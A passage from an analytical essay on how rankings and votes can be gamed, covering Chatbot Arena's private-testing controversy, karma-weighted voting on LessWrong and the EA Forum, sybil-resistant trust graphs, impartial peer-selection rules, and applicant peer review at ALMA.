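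A voting ring can use the same effect. A few early votes from its members may attract real ones, much as bought stars on GitHub seemed to attract a few real stars in the following month. By the time anyone investigates, most of the votes on the post may be genuine, and cancelling the fake ones will not remove the genuine votes they attracted.

### Counting only the best attempt

The LessWrong member who withdrew the least popular post to make room for another was choosing which attempts to leave public. AI companies have done the same on a much larger scale, in a ranking based on genuine votes.

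Chatbot Arena, a public website that began in 2023, ranks language models by asking visitors to compare them. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one, or declares a tie. The site converts these "battles" into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors who meet in pairs:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A) / 400))

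S_A and S_B are the two models' scores. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64 per cent of its battles against the other. Unlike a simple win rate, the scores account for the strength of opponents. A high ranking brings press coverage and influence in the industry.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million battles between 243 models from 42 providers. It found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best one's score. Meta had 27 private versions in the arena in a single month before it released Llama 4.

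Picking the best score makes a model look better than it is, even if every vote is honest. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions of a model, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the 27 scores will on average be about 20 points too high. With a 20-point lead over an equally good rival, the model would appear to win 53 per cent of their battles when it really wins half. With three versions, the highest score would on average be only about 8 points too high.

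If the site then collected enough new votes on the published model and discarded the earlier ones, the effect of luck would fade. In practice the versions also differ, and the company learns which ones arena visitors prefer. That advantage is real and would remain after any number of new votes, but it is specific to these voters. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models can overfit to the formats and subjects popular on the leaderboard, improving on those without improving in general.

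Companies also learn from the requests and votes they collect in battles. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2 per cent of the arena's data and OpenAI 20.4 per cent, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, together received 29.7 per cent. When the researchers raised the share of arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from arena requests, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Training on arena data therefore improved the model's results on similar requests, but the experiment did not measure how many places a company gained on the live leaderboard.

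On some days the arena also chose models from Google or OpenAI for up to 34 per cent of battles, about ten times the highest rate for the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. The arena officially listed 47 models as retired, but the researchers found that 205 of the 243 had quietly dropped out, and 64 per cent of those were open models. Removals also affect the models that remain, because the Bradley–Terry method compares two models partly through opponents that both have faced.

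Many of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, whose models compete in the arena. They began investigating after noticing that one of Cohere's models rarely appeared to visitors. They asked the organisers about it in November 2024, and a month later the arena published a policy promising consistent sampling. They believe their questions helped prompt the policy, but they continued to see differences in sampling. Cohere's interest is a reason to treat the paper's proposals with some care, though it hardly affects the count of 27 private versions.

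The operators rejected the charge of unfairness. They argued that any company may submit models for testing, and that it isn't unfair to one company if another chooses to run more tests. This answers a complaint about formal access, but the researchers say the operators had told only a few companies about the option. Choosing the best of 27 scores also biases the result, even if every competitor may do the same. Earlier in April 2025, after Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that differed from the one it released to the public, the operators had said they would tighten their policy.

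Singh and colleagues accept that private testing is useful because it lets the public try models still in development while keeping their names secret until release. They propose that the arena publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and limit each provider to perhaps three private versions at a time. They also propose that it retire the same proportion of proprietary and open models, list every removal, and return to a sampling rule that favours the pairs whose ranking is least certain. A limit of three would cut the gain from luck in the example above from 20 points to about 8, provided that a company could not start another three when the first tests ended. Publishing every score would help even without that condition, because readers could see all 27 results and judge the best one accordingly.

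## Giving more voting power to people with more votes

On LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), which run on the same software, a member's vote adds more to a score as the member collects karma, so popular writers gain more influence over which posts succeed next. Unlike the money in Good Heart Week, this extra voting power can be used only on the site.

Members can cast two kinds of vote. A single click gives a normal vote, worth 1 point, or 2 once the voter has 1,000 karma. Holding the button down gives a strong vote, which is worth between 1 and 16 points. LessWrong's *Vote Strength*, last edited in April 2024, and the EA Forum's *Vote strength* list the same values:

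| Karma needed | Strong vote | Karma needed | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 9 |
| 10 | 2 | 25,000 | 10 |
| 100 | 3 | 50,000 | 11 |
| 250 | 4 | 75,000 | 12 |
| 500 | 5 | 100,000 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 175,000 | 14 |
| 2,500 | 7 | 250,000 | 15 |
| 5,000 | 8 | 500,000 | 16 |

*EA Forum 2.0 Initial Announcement* (2018) proposed the system for the forum and said that two kinds of vote would help separate good posts from excellent ones that others should read.

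Suppose 50 members vote on a post. Ten of them have just over 10,000 karma and upvote it strongly, at 9 points each. The other forty have about 50 karma and downvote it strongly, at 2 points each. The post gets 90 points for and 80 against, ending at +10 although four-fifths of the voters downvoted it. If all 50 had cast normal votes, it would have ended at −20 and stayed off the front page, because the forum doesn't show posts with negative scores there.

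The outcome therefore depends partly on who bothers to hold the button down to cast a strong vote. Someone with 100 karma who always votes strongly adds 3 points per vote, while someone with 10,000 karma who rarely does so usually adds 2. Voters can gain influence by exaggerating, so the rule is not strategyproof. *Eliminate or Adjust Strong Upvotes to Improve the Forum* suggests clearer norms about when to use strong votes, but norms mainly restrain people who would have held back anyway. A commenter on *Revisiting the karma system* (2022) proposed a monthly allowance, which would restrain everybody.

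### When the loop settles

A hypothetical forum has two camps, one of 60 members and one of 30. Everyone starts with 100 karma. In each round, every member writes one post, which the author's whole camp upvotes and the other camp ignores.

If a vote's weight were proportional to the voter's karma, say 1 point per 100 karma, members of the larger camp would each gain 60 karma in the first round and members of the smaller camp 30. Karma, and with it the weight of each member's votes, would multiply by 1.6 every round in the larger camp and by 1.3 in the smaller one. A vote from the larger camp would count for about eight times as much as one from the smaller camp after ten rounds, and about 64 times as much after twenty. Since the larger camp also has twice the members, it would then have about 128 times the voting power.

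In general, if n is the size of a camp, K the karma of each of its members and w(K) the weight of a vote, then K grows at a rate of

dK/dt = n × w(K)

The gap in vote weight between the camps depends on the shape of w:

- If w is proportional to K, the ratio of the two camps' vote weights grows without limit.
- If w rises with the square root of K, the ratio settles at n₁/n₂, here 2, so the larger camp ends up with four times the voting power.
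- If w rises with the logarithm of K, the ratio falls back towards 1, and the larger camp ends up with about twice the voting power, in line with its numbers.

The real schedule is close to logarithmic. Between 100 and 500,000 karma, each point of strong vote takes on average about 1.9 times as much karma as the one before. If members of the larger camp each have 11,000 karma and members of the smaller one each have 5,000, their strong votes are worth 9 and 8 points, and the camps' combined power is 540 to 240, or 2.25 to 1. Strong votes are also capped at 16 points, which would eventually stop the loop even if the steps were less steep.

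One of the people behind the 2018 announcement defended the schedule with a similar calculation in its comments. If each level has half as many members as the one below, the average strong vote is worth only 2 points, or 3 if members vote in proportion to their level. On the second assumption, though, the 3 per cent of members whose strong votes are worth 6 or more would account for about 27 per cent of all points. A small minority's votes can matter a great deal on a comment that few people vote on.

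The model also assumes that nobody leaves. A downvote lowers its target's karma, so it can also lower their voting power. A participant in a 2025 EA Forum debate described losing voting power this way after a heated dispute, and had since largely left the site. If half of the smaller camp leaves, the larger camp's advantage in numbers doubles to four to one, whatever the voting-power schedule.

### Does karma show good judgement?

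The case for weighting votes is based on the premise that people whose posts get upvoted are better at recognising good posts. According to the 2018 announcement, someone who has contributed to a community should also have more say about its content than someone who has just opened an account.

Critics reply that popular members aren't necessarily experts. A member can earn a lot of karma from a post about the forum's font, or by writing often. In the discussion of *Revisiting the karma system*, one of the EA Forum's most prolific commenters wrote that they ranked high mainly because they had written many comments that received one or two normal upvotes each. Another participant thought that long activity might show that someone knows what other members think, but hardly that they know what is true. A reader of *LW 2.0 Strategic Overview*, the plan for LessWrong's relaunch, expected some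 good commenters to make bad moderators, and would have given extra weight to one particular person's votes even if that person never commented.

Defenders answer that karma need not be a perfect measure to be useful. That seems right, but it supports a modest weight more clearly than a large one. A standard result about voting says how much weight a given difference in judgement deserves. If every voter is either right or wrong about a post, independently of the others, and a voter is right with probability p, the best weight is proportional to

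log(p / (1 − p))

If members with 50 karma are right 60 per cent of the time, members with 10,000 karma would have to be right about 86 per cent of the time to justify a vote of 9 points against their 2. Justifying 16 points against a newcomer's 1 would require accuracy of over 99.8 per cent, if the newcomer is also right 60 per cent of the time. Experienced members might well deserve double weight on these terms, but the largest vote weights are hard to justify by accuracy. They are a little easier to defend as a precaution against new accounts whose owners nobody knows.

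Some members would rather improve the measure. One suggested considering the average points per vote that a member's writing receives, which would reward quality over quantity. Another worried that this would lead people to write for a few enthusiasts who vote strongly, and make them more cautious about commenting.

### Does it carry over between topics?

Each member has one karma total, which sets the weight of their vote on every subject. Somebody who earned 10,000 karma by writing about animal welfare has a 9-point vote on a post about monetary policy. *Revisiting the karma system* compares this to asking a mathematician who won the Fields Medal for lessons in improvised theatre.

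A supporter of wider differences in voting power replied that a fairly large fraction of posts are general, and guessed that members with powerful votes mostly stay away from topics they don't know. If that guess is right, the objection is much weaker. The forum could check the guess against its own records. The same supporter liked the idea of separate karma for each topic but doubted it was worth the work.

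### Cheap moderation and groupthink

In *Poll*, Howard (2025) asked members of the EA Forum whether voting power should rise with karma. He worried about groupthink, in which a group drifts towards agreement because dissent is penalised. In his account, people who hold the dominant views collect karma, gain voting power and use it to upvote one another's posts. Their downvotes hide dissenting posts and discourage the people who wrote them.

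Toby Tremlett, of the forum's team, replied that weighted votes help make moderation sustainable there. He usually agreed with the negative scores he saw on posts, and most of the time he did not see members using strong downvotes to suppress good posts. Another participant was unimpressed by the reduction in moderation work, since volunteers moderate a Reddit community about the spreadsheet program Excel that is roughly three times as active. A third pointed out that the forum must also handle sudden crises, such as the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had funded many effective altruist projects.

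Weighting saves moderators work because a few trusted people can hide a bad comment, but they can also hide a good one. A participant in the poll's discussion gave the example of a comment with nine normal upvotes worth 2 points each and three strong downvotes worth 9, 8 and 7. Its score is 18 − 24 = −6, low enough for the forum to collapse it, even though three quarters of the voters upvoted it. The participant suggested that, when the site decides whether to hide something, at most a third of the votes on each side should count as strong. The full weights would still apply to ranking posts. In the example, the downvotes would then total 9 + 2 + 2 = 13, and the comment would stay visible at +5.

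People disagree about how much a negative score keeps a post from being read. Somebody who had looked at LessWrong's reader statistics said that many of the most active voters use a page listing all posts, where a negative score attracts slightly more attention than a low positive one. But some EA Forum members said they rarely looked beyond the front page.

Czynski's *Weighted Voting Delenda Est* makes a more psychological objection. Readers already give extra credit to what respected members write. Weighted votes extend this credit to everything those members upvote, because readers know that a high score partly reflects the approval of established members. The EA Forum also applies authors' strong votes to their own posts by default, so a post by someone with 10,000 karma starts at 9 and a newcomer's starts at 1. This head start could matter, since a first upvote can have a lasting effect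 on a comment's score.

A member of the LessWrong team replied to Czynski that new writers kept arriving, earning reputation and shaping the site's culture, with very little internal politicking. On this view, weighting is a bet that the existing culture is healthy, and the bet was going fairly well. The person who believes they first proposed weighted voting on LessWrong agreed that Czynski had identified a big downside, though not necessarily one that outweighed the benefits.

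### What would decide it

A commenter on Czynski's essay explained that complaints about a site's quality don't settle whether weighted votes help, because weighting might still be hiding even worse posts. The value of weighting depends on whether members with high karma judge better than others, and whether their votes bury valuable posts by outsiders.

Both sites store every vote, so they could recalculate old scores with all votes equal and look at the posts whose rank changes most. A participant in the 2022 debate proposed a similar comparison but noted that there is no agreed standard of quality to judge it by. LessWrong's annual review of older posts could serve as that standard, though many of the same established members vote in it. A better standard would be ratings from outside specialists, given a sample of posts with the names and scores removed. The sites could then check whether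 the weighted or the unweighted ranking is closer to the specialists' ratings. If the weighted ranking does better on general posts and worse on technical ones, the problem is that judgement doesn't carry over between topics.

Groupthink is harder to test, because members who left can't answer a poll on the forum. The sites could count how many newcomers came back after one or two strong votes pushed their first posts below zero, and compare that with how many came back after many people disliked their posts.

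### Votes from people the reader trusts

LessWrong's relaunch plan had included a more ambitious idea, called eigenkarma, that applied PageRank to karma. PageRank, the method Google's search engine first used to rank web pages, gives a link more weight when many good links point to the page it comes from. Under eigenkarma, a vote would count for more when it came from somebody whom well-regarded people had upvoted. One reader objected that communities are excellent at collusion and would game the system. Another answered that PageRank had worked very well for Google, which faces more attackers with stronger motives than a forum does.

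A later prototype, EigenKarma, replaces the shared score with a personal trust graph for each reader, a network of people built from the reader's own upvotes. Volunteers were testing it in several online communities by early 2023. When a reader upvotes someone, that person joins the reader's graph, and a little trust also passes to the people that person has upvoted. Two readers can therefore see different karma for the same author.

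A simple version of the calculation gives the reader 1 unit of trust, and everybody passes on 80 per cent of what they receive, in proportion to their upvotes:

trust in j = 0.8 × the sum over i of (trust in i × the share of i's upvotes that went to j)

Suppose a reader has upvoted Ana three times and Ben once. The reader's trust in Ana is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, and their trust in Ben is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. The reader has never come across Kim, but Ana gave Kim one of her two upvotes and Ben gave Kim his only one. The reader's trust in Kim is therefore 0.8 × (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.4. It stays at 0.4 even if a thousand strangers upvote Kim, as long as neither the reader nor anyone the reader trusts has ever upvoted those strangers.

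### Why the scoring rule needs a starting point

Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that this kind of protection requires a personal or otherwise fixed starting point. A reputation function is a rule that turns a record of who has endorsed whom into a score for each account. It is symmetric if, as Traupman puts it, reputations stay the same when somebody relabels the accounts, so scores depend only on the pattern of endorsements. Cheng and Friedman showed that no symmetric reputation function, apart from useless ones such as a rule that gives everybody the same score, can resist an attacker who opens multiple accounts.

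For example, suppose a forum has four people, Bo, Cy and Di have each upvoted Ada, and Bo wants to be at the top. Bo opens four accounts called Ada 2, Bo 2, Cy 2 and Di 2, and has the last three upvote the first. The fake accounts now have the same pattern of votes as the real ones. A rule that ignores names must give Ada 2 the same score as Ada, so Bo controls an account with the joint highest reputation. Making the rule more complicated doesn't help, because Bo can copy any pattern of votes that the rule rewards.

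Karma-weighted voting is symmetric in this sense. Suppose one person opens 50 accounts on a site with LessWrong's schedule, and each account posts a comment that the other 49 strongly upvote. This gives each account 49 karma and raises its strong vote to 2 points. After seven such rounds, each has 1,176 karma and a 6-point strong vote, so together the accounts can add 300 points to any post. The weights themselves do little to prevent this, though moderators would probably notice 350 comments that only these accounts upvote, as moderators on other sites notice cruder vote fraud.

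Cheng and Friedman also showed that some asymmetric functions resist fake accounts, including some that score accounts from one participant's point of view. In one of these, each upvote is like a pipe that can carry one unit, and an account's score is the maximum flow to it from the reader. In the example above, Ana scores 3 and Ben 1. Kim scores 2, one unit through Ana and one through Ben. If Kim opens a fake account and upvotes it a thousand times, the fake account scores at most 2, because everything that reaches it has to pass through the two real upvotes Kim received.

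Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, point out a gap in this protection. Cheng and Friedman required that no fake account score higher than its owner, or overtake anyone the owner could not. Maximum flow meets that standard, but the fake accounts' scores can still add up. If Kim's own account scores 2, Kim opens 50 more that score 2 each, and a site uses the scores as vote weights, Kim has 102 points of voting power instead of 2. A site can close the gap by calculating the flow to all voters at once, so that accounts relying on the same two upvotes have to share two units.

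Personalised PageRank, which starts from one reader's trust as in the calculation above, is easier to exploit. Stannat and colleagues describe an attacker who adds a single fake account and links it heavily to the real one in both directions. If Kim and the fake upvote only each other, 64 per cent of the trust that reaches Kim comes back after two steps, then 64 per cent of that, and so on. Kim's trust rises from 0.4 to 0.4 / (1 − 0.64) = 1.11, above Ana's 0.6. Two real friends who upvoted nobody else would get the same benefit without intending fraud. A site that uses trust graphs therefore has to choose its formula carefully, because starting from one reader's trust does not prevent this by itself.

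### What personal trust costs newcomers

Nobody has upvoted a newcomer, so under a strict trust graph their first post scores zero for every reader and a filtered feed will not show it. Someone other readers already trust has to find the post another way and upvote it. A newcomer with an unfamiliar view probably can't arrange this unless they already know a member. Established communities tend to favour insiders anyway, but a trust graph makes the preference automatic. A reader of the EigenKarma proposal raised this concern about gatekeeping, along with groupthink and polarisation. A site can reduce the effect with an unfiltered page for new posts, if enough trusted members are willing to read it.

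New readers have a related problem, because they have no upvotes to build a graph from. A site could lend them the trust of a few named accounts until they have their own. One reader of LessWrong's relaunch plan wanted to root the whole site's karma in such accounts, and argued that a system open to multiple-account attacks could not safely aim for fairness. Whoever chose the accounts would then decide who has influence.

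Personal trust scores can also reveal who votes for whom. In the EigenKarma prototype, someone could create a new account, upvote one person and see roughly that person's trust graph. Members who want their votes kept secret might then vote less candidly or not at all.

A site can instead give unknown accounts a small vote, as LessWrong and the EA Forum do with 1 point. But the site cannot distinguish a sincere newcomer from an attacker's fiftieth account, so 50 fresh accounts can cast 50 points, more than three members at the 16-point maximum. Giving unknown accounts more weight treats newcomers better, but it also gives more influence to anyone who opens accounts in bulk.

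## Choosing leaders when the voters are also the candidates

In January 2022 Robert Lewandowski won FIFA's award for the best male footballer of 2021, with 48 points to runner-up Lionel Messi's 44, according to Goal's *Revealed*. Both men could vote for the award because they captained their national teams. When Messi accepted the Ballon d'Or in November 2021, he had said that Lewandowski deserved one too. Lewandowski put Messi second on his FIFA ballot, but Messi listed Neymar, Kylian Mbappé and Karim Benzema and left Lewandowski out, according to Sports Illustrated's *How National Team Captains, Coaches Voted for FIFA Best Player Awards* (2022).

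Messi may have preferred the other three, two of whom played for his club. His ballot also mattered little, because captains decided only a quarter of the result, and coaches, journalists and fans decided the rest. *Biases in Voting* (Coupé, Gergaud and Noury, 2016) studied an earlier FIFA award and found that people who voted for Messi were more likely than others to also vote for his main rival, Cristiano Ronaldo, which suggests they weren't voting tactically. But few of those voters were candidates, so few had anything to gain by leaving a rival out.

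When a platform's members choose moderators from among themselves, every ambitious member faces this temptation. Weighting votes by karma could make it worse, because the members most likely to win would also have the most voting weight.

### When places are limited

In *Sum of Us*, Alon, Fischer and colleagues study how well any rule can choose leaders when the voters are also the candidates. In their model, each member may vote for any number of others, or for nobody, and the rule picks exactly k members. They judge a rule by the total votes its chosen members received, as a share of the total for the k members with the most votes. Because members in the model care only about getting a place themselves, a rule is strategyproof if no member can improve their own chance of a place by changing their ballot.

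Picking the members with the most votes fails this test. Suppose a forum has one vacancy, Ines and Jon have 20 votes each, and ties go to the older account, which is Jon's. If one of Jon's votes came from Ines, she can win by withdrawing it.

A threshold rule avoids the problem. Stack Overflow does not limit how many members can earn editing rights, so a member gets no closer to them by refusing to upvote a good answer. Members are tempted to withhold votes when the number of places is fixed, because one member's gain is then another's loss. A site that uses thresholds gives its members less reason to vote against one another, but it gives up control over how many people hold a power.

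### Why no fixed rule works

A deterministic rule always gives the same result for the same ballots. Such a rule fails even with one place and two members. Members 1 and 2 vote for each other, and the rule has to pick one of them, say member 1. If member 2 then withdraws the vote for member 1, a strategyproof rule must still pick member 1, because otherwise member 2 would gain by withdrawing. The rule then picks a member with no votes over the member with the only vote.

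Alon and colleagues proved that the same thing happens with any number of members, as long as there are fewer places than members. No deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee even a small fixed share of the best possible vote total. It is surprising that this holds even when only one member is left out, because the rule then only has to avoid excluding someone who received all the votes.

Their proof applies a counting argument to ballots on which every vote goes to the same person. Suppose three members, Ines, Jon and Kofi, are competing for two places. If all the ballots are blank, the rule still has to leave somebody out, say Kofi. Now suppose Ines and Jon can each either vote for Kofi or leave their ballot blank, while Kofi's ballot stays blank. If either of them votes for Kofi, he is the only member who has received a vote, so the rule must give him a place.

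| Votes for Kofi | Who gets the two places | Places for Ines and Jon |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ines and Jon | 2 |
| From Ines only | Kofi and one other | 1 |
| From Jon only | Kofi and one other | 1 |
| From both | Kofi and one other | 1 |

Ines and Jon get five places in total over the four cases. Ines's own vote must not affect whether she gets a place. If she gets one when only Jon votes for Kofi, she must also get one when they both do, and the other two cases pair up in the same way. She therefore gets an even number of places over the four cases, and so does Jon. Their total must then be even, but five is odd, so the rule cannot exist. With n members and k places, the members other than Kofi get 2^(n−1) × (k − 1) + 1 places in total, which is always odd.

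The theorem depends on two assumptions, that the rule must fill every place and that members may leave their ballots blank. Alon and colleagues think both are realistic, and they are probably right about most elections. But a site that can leave a post vacant can do better. In *Impartial Selection with Additive Guarantees via Iterated Deletion*, Cembrano, Fischer and colleagues give a deterministic rule for filling a single place when each person has one vote. The rule goes down the list from the most popular member, deleting the votes that leading members cast, and fills the place only if somebody still has enough votes to pass a higher threshold. With n voters, the winner is never more than √(8n) votes behind the most popular member, and if the place stays empty, nobody had more than √(8n) votes. With 1,000 voters, that limit is 89 votes.

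The protection disappears when members can vote for as many people as they like. For some sets of ballots in which one member has everyone else's vote, every deterministic strategyproof rule then picks either nobody or somebody with no votes.

### Counting only votes from other groups

Alon and colleagues get round their own theorem with chance. Their random partition rule works as follows:

1. Put each member at random into one of m groups.
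2. Divide the k places among the groups as equally as possible, and decide at random which groups get any that are left over.
3. Cross out every vote between members of the same group.
4. In each group, pick the members with the most remaining votes.

If a group has too few members to fill its places, the rule draws the remaining winners at random from everyone else.

Suppose six members, A to F, are choosing two moderators from among themselves, and the draw puts A, B and C in one group and D, E and F in the other.

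| Member | Votes came from | All votes | Votes from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| B | A, C, D | 3 | 1 |
| C | E, F | 2 | 2 |
| D | Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| E | A, B, D | 3 | 2 |
| F | Nobody | 0 | 0 |

The rule picks C and E, who have five votes between them, although the best pair, B and E, has six. B loses the place because two of B's three supporters were in B's own group.

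In an ordinary count, C would have been tempted to withdraw the vote for B, because that would have tied them. Under the partition rule, C's vote for B does not count because they are in the same group. Only votes for members of the other group count, and those members are competing for a different place, so nobody's vote can affect their own chances.

With two groups, the rule collects on average at least a quarter of the best total. Fischer and Klimm's *Optimal Impartial Selection* repeats the explanation for the case of a single place, where the winner comes from one group and the other group only votes. The most popular member is in the candidates' group half the time, and on average half of their supporters are in the other group, which gives a quarter. The share is this low only when a single member has a single vote. Fischer and Klimm's formula guarantees about 44 per cent if the most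 popular member has 10 votes, and 48 per cent if they have 100.

The expected result approaches the best total as the number of places grows. To achieve this, Alon and colleagues set the number of groups at about the cube root of the number of places, so with 1,000 places there are ten groups, and the rule crosses out only about a tenth of the votes. Many more groups would keep more votes, but each group has a fixed number of places, and chance may put too many of the strongest members in one of them.

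Aziz, Lev and colleagues (2016), in *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment*, deal with the uneven groups by giving each group places in proportion to the points it receives. Each member must divide exactly one point among people outside their own group, so nobody can win extra places for their group. This only helps with three or more groups, because two equal groups always receive half the points each. In simulations, this rule picked more of the truly best candidates than other strategyproof rules did.

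### One winner

Filling a single place is the hardest case. No strategyproof rule, even one that uses chance, can guarantee that the winner's expected votes exceed half of the highest total. Two members are enough to show this. When they vote for each other, at least one of them has at most a one-half chance of being chosen. If that member withdraws their vote, their chance stays the same, because their own ballot cannot affect it. They now have the only vote, so the winner's expected votes are at most half of the highest total.

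Fischer and Klimm found a rule that reaches this limit. It takes members one at a time in random order and judges each by the votes of those who came before. The limit comes from an election with one vote, and rules can do better when the most popular member has very many votes. In that case, Fischer and Klimm's rule guarantees close to three quarters of the highest vote total, and a rule by Bousquet and colleagues can get arbitrarily close to all of it.

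Information from outside the election can also help. *Impartial Selection with Predictions* (Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm, 2025) gives the rule a forecast of who will get the most votes, which on a forum might come from last year's results. When a site fills many places, the rule guarantees that the winners' combined votes are nearly the highest possible total if the forecast is right, and about 63 per cent of that total if it is wrong.

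### Pairs who trade votes

All these guarantees assume that members act alone. A stricter requirement is that the rule also withstand agreements, so that no group of members can change their ballots together in a way that improves every one of their chances. Drawing names at random, without looking at the ballots, meets this requirement and collects on average k/n of the best total, where n is the number of members. Alon and colleagues proved that no rule can guarantee more than k/(n − 1), even if it only has to withstand agreements between two people. With 1,000 members and 10 places, a random draw guarantees 1 per cent of the best total, and no rule can guarantee more than 1.001 per cent.

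The same numbers show why. When every ballot is blank, the members' chances add up to 10, so at least two members, say Ines and Jon, each have a chance of 10/999 or less. Suppose they agree to vote for each other. A rule that withstands pairs cannot let both gain, so at least one, say Ines, still has a chance of 10/999 or less. If she then takes back her vote for Jon, her own chance does not change. She is now the only member with any votes, yet the rule picks her at most about 1 per cent of the time.

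So no method of counting can both reward votes reliably and make voting rings pointless. This is less of a problem in practice, because the argument again relies on an election with hardly any votes. In a real election, where popular members have hundreds of sincere votes, two friends who trade votes gain only one vote each. A ring of 50 is a more serious problem, because it can add 49 votes to each member's total.

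Random groups don't reduce a ring's share of the vote, because with ten groups the rule keeps about 90 per cent of both the traded votes and the honest ones. They don't reduce the share of one person with many accounts either, since most of the extra accounts will land outside the main account's group.

But a site that suspects a ring can choose the groups itself instead of assigning them at random. Aziz and colleagues point out that their rule withstands any agreement among members of one group, so an organiser can put likely colluders together, where their votes for one another don't count. This is useful when the evidence is uncertain, as with the suspicious clusters of accounts on Stack Overflow. Two honest specialists placed in the same group lose each other's votes, whereas they would lose their accounts if the site suspended them. Grouping suspects together works only against rings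 that the site has noticed.

### Popularity, effort and friends

The guarantees are all shares of the highest vote total, so they are only useful to the extent that votes measure merit. If members vote for whoever writes the funniest posts, the partition rule will favor those writers. A rule that discards half of the votes also makes the result depend more on luck. A strategyproof rule removes one reason to vote insincerely but does not give members a reason to vote carefully. Fischer and Klimm suggest adding separate rewards for truthful assessment, which they say needs more study.

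The model also assumes that members don't mind who else wins. Alon and colleagues relax this a little by showing that the partition rule still works if members are pleased when the people they voted for win, because a vote can only help its recipient. But this treats each vote as a sincere judgement of merit, and members may vote for a friend they know to be unsuitable. *Biases in Voting* found that voters for the FIFA award were four times as likely to choose somebody from their own national or league team. The effect on the totals was fairly small, apparently because every candidate had compatriots and teammates among the voters, whereas a newcomer to a forum has no such supporters.

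Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński (2025), in *Peer Selection with Friends and Enemies*, study a harder case, in which members also care who wins if they don't. A giver wants to award a grant to a member in need. The members all know who is needy, but the giver does not. Each member would most like to win the grant themselves, and would otherwise prefer it to go to a friend, then to somebody neutral, and last to an enemy. If the giver knows who is neutral towards whom, a simple rule can work. A candidate is eligible only if everybody neutral towards them confirms that they are in need, and the giver picks an eligible candidate at random. Neutral members gain nothing by lying. The rule always finds a needy person, provided that for any two members there is somebody neutral towards both.

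If the giver does not know these relationships, no strategyproof rule can always pick a needy person. Two fallback rules still do better than choosing the recipient at random. One is based on letting a randomly chosen member decide, and the other on comparing only two randomly chosen candidates. A forum has partial information about these relationships because it can see who regularly upvotes whom. It could use those votes as a rough guide to friendships, although members who knew this might start to hide them.

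### Applicants who judge one another

Scientists who apply for the same money or equipment are both voters and candidates if the funder asks them to review one another's proposals. *Telescope Time Without Tears* (Merrifield and Saari, 2009) proposed this for allocating telescope time. Each applicant would rank a handful of rival proposals, and anyone who didn't would forfeit their own. To discourage careless or spiteful rankings, applicants would get a boost if their ranking resembled the final consensus.

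The US National Science Foundation tried a version with such a bonus in a programme on sensors, but it was not strategyproof. Aziz and colleagues object that the bonus rewards reviewers for guessing what others think, but add that dropping it might be worse, since reviewers could then gain by marking down their rivals. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) cites an analysis by Naghizadeh and Liu, who argued that the pilot favoured uncontroversial proposals and that even two colluding applicants could do significant harm.

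Reviewers are strongly tempted to mark rivals down when they give scores. *Catch Me if I Can* (2020) discusses an experiment by Balietti and colleagues in which the average score decided the ranking, so the best tactic was to give everybody else the lowest possible score. *Strategyproofing Peer Assessment via Partitioning* (Dhull, Jecmen and colleagues, 2022) cites a controlled experiment in which people did act on such incentives. If reviewers must rank proposals instead, they cannot put them all last, and the best tactic depends on how good their own proposal is.

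ALMA, a large radio telescope in Chile, has had applicants rank each other's proposals since 2021. Each team names one reviewer, who ranks ten other proposals, and the observatory combines the rankings into one list. It left out a bonus for agreeing with the consensus. Donovan Meyer, Corvillón and colleagues (2022) say in *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process* that such a bonus could penalise honest disagreement. ALMA does warn that reviewing in bad faith may disqualify the reviewer's own proposal.

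ALMA's method is not strategyproof either, because reviewers' own proposals compete with the ones they rank. But a single reviewer has little to gain from ranking dishonestly. Moving some proposals down a ranking moves at least one other up, so the reviewer could overtake at most nine rivals, and the 2025 list had 1,595 proposals. Overtaking nine could still matter to a team just short of the cut-off, though reviewers don't know where the cut-off will fall.

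*Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026) compared about 8,000 proposals reviewed by applicants to about 12,000 reviewed by expert panels in earlier years. The two methods favoured much the same regions, scientific fields and kinds of applicant, and individual reviewers disagreed widely under both. This suggests that self-interest did not distort the overall pattern. However, the study did not test for strategic rankings, and the observatory began hiding applicants' names at about the time it changed the method.

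Funders have adopted the idea mainly to save time. According to a UK government report, a trial by UKRI, the country's main public research funder, took 53 to 65 per cent less time than its usual calls. UKRI (2026) has since published rules for another such call.

The partition rule has been tested mostly in simulations and on records of past conferences. It would make applicants' reviews strategyproof, but it also restricts who can review what. If the two people who understand a topic best land in the same group, neither may review the other's proposal. Dhull and colleagues score each possible pairing of reviewer and proposal for expertise, then compare the best assignment under a partition with the best one without it. A random split into two equal groups keeps at least half of the total expertise on average. In the worst case, no split can keep more than (r + 1)/(2r + 1) of it, where r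 is the number of reviews each person writes. With three reviews each, that limit is 57 per cent. Results on real data were better than this worst case. For submissions to ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, the researchers chose groups with expertise in mind and got highly expert assignments without making one group noticeably stronger than the other.

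## How much weight to give a count that people can manipulate

The partition rule stops members from gaining by misjudging their rivals, but members can still raise their own totals by buying votes or padding an edit count. A site that cannot prevent this can choose how much influence each extra point brings. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model shows how strongly to reward a count to get the right work done. For an institution that instead uses a score to identify the right people, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2021) concludes that the score should get less weight than a regression on the institution's own data would suggest.

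### The model

People in the model differ in their natural level and their gaming ability. Natural level, η, is the score a person would have if nothing depended on it, and it represents merit in the model. Gaming ability, γ, covers anything that helps a person raise the score without getting better, such as spare time, technical skill or a lack of scruples.

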